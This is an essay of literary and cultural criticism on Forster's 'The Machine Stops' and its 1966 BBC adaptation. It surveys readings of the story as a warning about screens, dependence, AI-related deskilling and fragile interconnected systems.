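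March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, offers another reading of the programme, as a comment on a growing screen culture. He groups it with two works of 1968, Michael Frayn's novel *A Very Private Life* and Nigel Kneale's television play *The Year of the Sex Olympics*. This reading doesn't depend on any lost scene, since the programme centres on people who live through screens. Scovell (2025), in *The first time sci-fi was presented as serious drama*, also emphasises the screens, but sees them as a prophecy of the internet. The screens were already in Forster's story in 1909, before television existed. By 1966 viewers could watch them on a screen at home, which gave the material a new point even if the writers added nothing.

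### Does the Machine have a mind?

We Are Cult calls the Machine "sentient", and Couzens describes it as "what would now be called a supercomputer" that rules everyone's lives. If they are right, the people in the play have submitted to another being rather than to their own equipment and the committees that run it.

Forster's text supports the second view. Kuno reminds his mother that men made the Machine, "Great men, but men". Human committees publish the Book, refuse permission, threaten punishment and handle complaints, and human workers perform duties that each understands only in part. The only central installation Forster mentions is a power station, and he describes nothing that gathers information and makes decisions for the whole Machine.

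Some of Forster's sentences do attribute wishes to the Machine. It "desired" not to hand on Kuno's type, it refuses Vashti's requests for euthanasia, and it can have no mercy on atavism. But in the first case, the previous sentence has already attributed the refusal to the Committee. The narrator uses "the Machine" as its inhabitants do, much as people speak of what the market wants. Forster is plainly mocking this habit by the time a lecturer asks everyone to manage without beds because he feels sure that the Machine would wish it.

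Kuno makes the best case that the Machine has a mind, but he describes a system that has escaped control, and such a system needn't think. He says that the Machine is the only thing underground that really lives, that it develops but "not on our lines", and that it would let people die if it could work without them. He also compares people to blood corpuscles in its arteries, and an organism's blood circulates without anyone planning it. The Mending Apparatus can likewise find a gap, close it and clear the area by responding to damage. The collapse also makes more sense if the Machine has no mind, because a thinking Machine might be expected to notice that it was failing and tell someone. Forster's Machine sends no warning, and a committee delivers the bad news.

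The programme may have made the Machine seem more alive than Forster did. Its pulsating membranes, continuous throb and tentacles that seize a fugitive would give that impression. None of the published descriptions mentions the Central Committee, and if Cavander and Donner dropped it, viewers would assume that the Machine itself was refusing Kuno's requests. But no reviewer quotes the Machine speaking or describes it making a decision. Plowright wrote in 1967 that it "becomes so complex there is no one left who can understand it", which is close to Forster. We Are Cult called the Machine "sentient" fifty years after the broadcast, but the article cites no scene to support this.

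### Forster's letter

Forster was 87 when the programme was broadcast, and he liked it. Starburst's *DVD Review* quotes him as calling it a "magnificent production" that had "greatly moved" him, but doesn't give a date or say whom he told. Couzens says Forster wrote to the writers, which would mean Cavander and Donner. Both critics were reviewing the BFI's 2014 set and may have taken the quotation from the same booklet or documentary, so they shouldn't count as independent sources.

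The letter itself has not appeared in published work on Forster. Fordoński quotes Forster's praise for other adaptations, such as his calling Santha Rama Rau's *A Passage to India* an "excellent and sensitive dramatic version", but cites no letter about *The Machine Stops*. He notes that the only adapter Forster mentions in his private "Locked Diary", which runs to 1967, is Lance Sieveking, who dramatised several of the novels for radio. The original letter may be among Cavander's or Donner's papers, or in the BBC's files.

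The praise is still believable. Forster was often generous to adapters, but not always. In 1945, when the BBC broadcast a radio version of "The Eternal Moment" without consulting him, he complained of "aesthetic obtuseness" to its head of productions.

Cult TV Lounge reports that Forster "apparently" thought the programme improved on his story, but gives no source. In the part of the letter that Starburst quotes, Forster praises the production and describes its effect on him, but does not compare it to his story. The blog's claim could come from another part of the letter, but it could just as easily be an exaggeration of "magnificent", and there is no good reason to repeat it as Forster's opinion until someone produces the text.

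## How the story and the programme are used in arguments about dependence

Writers who bring *The Machine Stops* into an argument about technology nearly always mean the story. Of eight sampled essays on the story published since 2012, only two mention the programme. March-Russel gives it a few lines as one stage in the story's changing reputation. Will Gompertz's lockdown review for the BBC, *The Machine Stops* (2020), includes stills of Yvonne Mitchell and Michael Gothard but refers to the programme only in the captions. Tearle's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* mentions a Level 42 song about the story but not the television version.

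The story is free online and takes less than an hour to read, while the programme was hard to see until 2014. Critics thought little of the story when the BBC adapted it. Alastair Benn, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, quotes K. W. Gransden, who in 1962 called it "the longest and most tedious of the stories", and Alan Wilde, who in 1965 found it too schematic and didactic. March-Russel dates the rise in the story's reputation to the early 1990s, when theorists of the internet read it as an account of virtual reality and the Web.

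The wider arguments about dependence all start from Forster's text, but one modern reading starts from the programme. The BFI's essay suggests that viewers today might recognise Vashti and Friend as a parody of Facebook and Twitter. This reading also fits the story, though the programme's single Friend makes the parody easier to spot.

### Screens in place of contact

Gompertz thought the story an astonishingly accurate description of life in lockdown, with its video calls, online lectures and avoidance of touch. He also read it as a modern version of Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for reality. The Machine is the cave, and its information is the shadows. On this reading, people who have only ever seen copies cannot tell what the copies leave out. Vashti doesn't quite fit, because she knows the blue plate leaves things out and has decided it doesn't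 matter.

In *A Century Ago, E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Predicted How AI*, the law professor Daniel Solove builds his argument on Forster's remark that people long ago accepted something "good enough". Forster compares the plate to artificial fruit, whose makers ignore the bloom on a real grape. Solove thinks readers now accept AI summaries in the same way. When a search engine summarises a page, fewer people visit it, so its writer loses readers and may stop writing. Later summaries then have less first-hand material to draw on. Forster's lecturers similarly compile talks on the sea from earlier talks on the sea.

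Solove also complains that AI output is error-prone and hollow. This is a weaker point than the one about first-hand observation, because better models can correct those faults more easily than they can make up for a lack of first-hand observation. His own plot summary shows how second-hand ideas spread, because it repeats as fact the authorities' teaching that nobody can live on the surface, which Kuno disputes.

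In 1992 the philosopher Paul Standish used the story to criticise a purely negative idea of freedom, meaning freedom from interference. He called Forster's world a caricature of this freedom, in which people are safe but their lives are impoverished. This describes Vashti well, since nobody keeps her in her room, but it is less true of Kuno, whom the Committee threatens with Homelessness. Clarke (2020), in *The Blitz Spirit*, quoted a passage to a Virginia Woolf mailing list on the day Britain's first lockdown was announced.

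The lockdown comparison has an obvious weakness, which Wood (2020), in *The Machine Stops by EM Forster*, pointed out within days of Gompertz's review. Forster's people live apart out of habit, not because a virus forces them to. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz made a more general objection in *Only Disconnect! A Pandemic Reading of E.M. Forster* (Nautilus, 2020). He thought Forster might be astonished that his Machine could draw people together and preserve their relationships. Perkowitz valued screens as a backup, and expected people to want above all to see and touch each other again once the emergency ended. Vashti has no such wish. Forster attacks the loss of that wish, and a video call between people who miss each other is no evidence of that loss. March-Russel notes the irony that Robert Willis, a former Dean of Canterbury, read the story aloud on YouTube in 2020.

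Tearle draws a different lesson from the pandemic, arguing that most critics overlook how well Forster foresaw "safetyism", the avoidance of even mild risks at the expense of living. Vashti's anger at the attendant who tries to stop her falling supports his reading. But the attendant's touch only offends Vashti's sense of decency, whereas touching a stranger in 2020 could pass on a dangerous disease.

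### Comfort and the loss of ability

In his introduction to a 2021 edition of the story, Dominic Pettman compares people who can't part from their machines to overgrown babies on electronic umbilical cords. The image suggests both comfort and helplessness, as do the programme's womb-like sets. But an umbilical cord keeps a child alive until it can live without one, whereas Forster's society kills the infants who seem most able to live without the Machine.

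The computer scientist Stuart Russell has turned this worry into an argument about AI. He was discussing the story by November 2016, when Harris (2016) listed it in the notes to a podcast with him. He returned to it in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an 80,000 Hours interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell says that children who grow up in the wild don't teach themselves to speak, let alone do physics, and he infers that curiosity and skill come from culture. Every generation has to learn them again, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years in total. People made the effort because society would otherwise have fallen apart, and grades and Nobel prizes exist to encourage it. If machines did all the work, that need would disappear, and Russell thinks the culture of learning could then decay very rapidly.

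He calls the story "a pretty good exploration" of the result, and jokes that Forster invented the MOOC, a free online course open to anyone. He describes a future without purpose or autonomy as a disaster and mentions it alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable biosphere.

Russell says that nobody in the story has a useful job, which isn't quite right. Air-ships have attendants, and workers look after their own portions of the Machine. This makes the danger look worse, because having a job doesn't save them from it.

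Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. Since people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, he argues, a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Vashti is a hard case for this proposal because Russell wants machines to learn what people prefer from how they behave, and almost everything she does suggests that she wants her room, her buttons and the blinds drawn. A machine would have to give more weight to what she might have wanted if she had grown up differently, and it could hardly learn that by watching her. The Cosmos Institute's essay on AI and the story describes two futures open to humanity and treats Vashti as the embodiment of one of them, a future of passivity and dependence.

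Jonsson concludes that the people in Forster's story have adapted to their way of life more culturally than biologically. Kuno builds up enough muscle to climb out in a fairly short time, and the society has to keep discouraging direct experience, which would be unnecessary if people had fully adapted to their rooms. If Jonsson is right, training could reverse much of their weakness, provided that they saw a reason to train before the emergency.

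Jonsson also raises the possibility that the society in the story is a straw man. It has abolished hunger and war, achieved material equality and given everyone time for culture, and some readers might enjoy living there. Forster turns readers against it from the first page with a windowless cell, cold colours and a woman he describes as a lump of flesh, so they feel disgust before they have weighed the benefits. He also leaves out the ways machines can strengthen people's contact with the world. A Strange Horizons column pairs the story, published in 1909, with Alice Ramsey's drive across the United States that year, which she began at 22.

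Medical researchers have measured one possible case of lost skill, though they make no link to Forster. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find bowel growths called polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. But they did not randomise the comparison, the mix of patients changed,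 and the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have affected the result significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the finding an early signal.

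A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and did no worse afterwards than at the start. The two studies used different AI systems and different measures. The Polish doctors also kept using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether, and a doctor who knows no help is coming may pay more attention. If so, the Polish doctors had become less vigilant but had not lost the ability to find adenomas.

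### Who can repair it

In *The Machine Stops*, Alper Konuralp describes half-remembering Forster's story during a recorded discussion about lost know-how. He could not recall the title or whether it was a book or a film, but he remembered that nobody understood the Machine. The discussion concerned abstraction, the practice in computing of hiding a system's inner workings so that people can use it without knowing them. Each layer of abstraction saves effort but gives people less reason to learn what lies underneath, so basic knowledge can disappear while everything still works. Konuralp and his colleague asked where AI was taking this process.

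The programme seems to make this argument more openly than the story, because its Kuno reportedly tells Vashti that nobody knows how to repair the Machine. The series had already explored the idea in two of its Isaac Asimov plays, *Sucker Bait* and *The Dead Past*, which, according to the BFI's essay, deal with academic training so specialised that it leaves dangerous gaps in knowledge.

Yet every specialised society depends on systems that few of its members understand. Most people who switch on a light could not repair a power station. Civilisation has long survived such widespread ignorance, so it is not fatal in itself. Jonsson's point that human beings could never give up their tools also applies here. Even Robinson Crusoe, the model of self-reliance, took some of his tools from a wreck.

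A householder whose electricity fails can call an electrician, who can consult an engineer, and a dissatisfied customer can go to another firm or a regulator. In Forster's society, Vashti can turn only to the committee responsible for the fault, and the Mending Apparatus has taken over the repairs that would once have taught people how the Machine's parts fit together. The story therefore gives a reason to keep training people who can trace a fault from one speciality to another, even during the long period when automatic repair makes them look unnecessary, but it gives no reason to fear specialisation as such.

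### One system and no fallback

The essayist Paul Kingsnorth uses Forster's "Machine" to mean the interconnected global economy. According to Benn, Kingsnorth interpreted blocked supply chains as a first sign that it was faltering. In an economy like that, a delay in one place causes shortages in others, and nobody outside the system can supply what is missing. March-Russel describes Kingsnorth's 2021 reading as being about climate change, which raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

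Kingsnorth's 2025 book *Against the Machine* uses "the Machine" to mean a whole technological culture, from the Industrial Revolution to AI. Many critics of industrial society have used the word in a similar way, so the title alone doesn't show that Forster influenced the book. Kingsnorth's meaning is also much broader than Forster's, whose Machine is a system with a power station and a repair department.

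The writer Leigh Turner, who first read the story in a Manchester classroom in 1973, sees it as an allegory of how precarious civilisation is. Jonsson blames the society's isolation from the outside world, and compares the Machine to a sinking ship that denies that the ocean exists and locks its passengers below deck.

Perkowitz thought he saw the Machine grinding to a halt in March 2020, when public health, government and trade were all in trouble at once. But the best reply to this comparison is also in his essay: the communications network kept working while the other systems faltered, and people used it to get food, see doctors and talk to their families. Because these systems were separate, one could partly make up for the others. In Forster's story, communication, light and air all fail within a short time because they belong to one Machine with one means of repair.

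Taylor, in *How an obscure 1909 novella that foretold the internet can guide us*, worries about long-term reliance on "a handful of unaccountable internet platforms". Relying on a few platforms is safer than relying on one, provided that they don't all depend on the same cables, chips or electricity supply. An engineer could check this for any real network, which would test Forster's warning better than comparing the network's screens with Vashti's.

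### Counting the predictions

Much of the story's modern fame rests on what Forster got right. In *A Novel Predicted A.I., Zoom, the Internet*, Bates repeats a list by the blogger Greg Olear that credits Forster with foreseeing Zoom, Reddit, Yelp, Spotify, YouTube and efficient air conditioning, among other things. Bates also dates the story to 1913–14, at least four years too late. An UnHerd essay calls it a prophecy of "the comprehensive decay we now face today". Gabrielle Bellot was more careful. In a passage quoted in The Millions' *E.M. Forster's Prescient Sci-Fi Story* (2020), she wrote that the story became famous for "supposedly" having envisioned social media.

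A list of the story's correct predictions means little without the wrong ones, and which predictions count as correct depends heavily on the critic. Tearle admires the story but admits that its air-ships soon looked dated. Forster also kept the pneumatic post, and expected that good communications would make people almost stop travelling, when they now travel far more than they did in 1909. Taylor warns against overstating the similarities with the present, because everyone in the story has food and shelter and nobody seems to have to work, "whereas our machines seem to have us working all hours". March-Russel counts the same part of the story as a success, because Vashti has less and less time to herself as the Machine takes over more tasks.

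The way readers have applied the story over time is another reason for caution. March-Russel traces how they have related it to virtual reality in the 1990s, gated communities in 2001, the limits of globalisation in 2010, the pandemic in 2020 and climate change in 2021. A story that fits each decade's main worry so easily is probably general enough to fit the next one too. This helps explain why it has lasted, but it makes any particular match less impressive.

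Forster was mainly making an argument, not a forecast. Tearle cites Forster's diary for January 1908, in which he complained that science was enslaving people to machines when it should have been freeing them. Forster turned that complaint, and his quarrel with Wells, into a plot. The science fiction writer Brian Aldiss called the story "overpraised" and moralising. Tearle thinks this unfair, but Aldiss at least judged the story as an argument with a moral. The accuracy of the gadgets has little bearing on that argument. Forster was wrong about air-ships, but he could still be right that people stop learning to repair machines that repair themselves. Likewise, the arrival of video calls does not make the collapse he described more likely.
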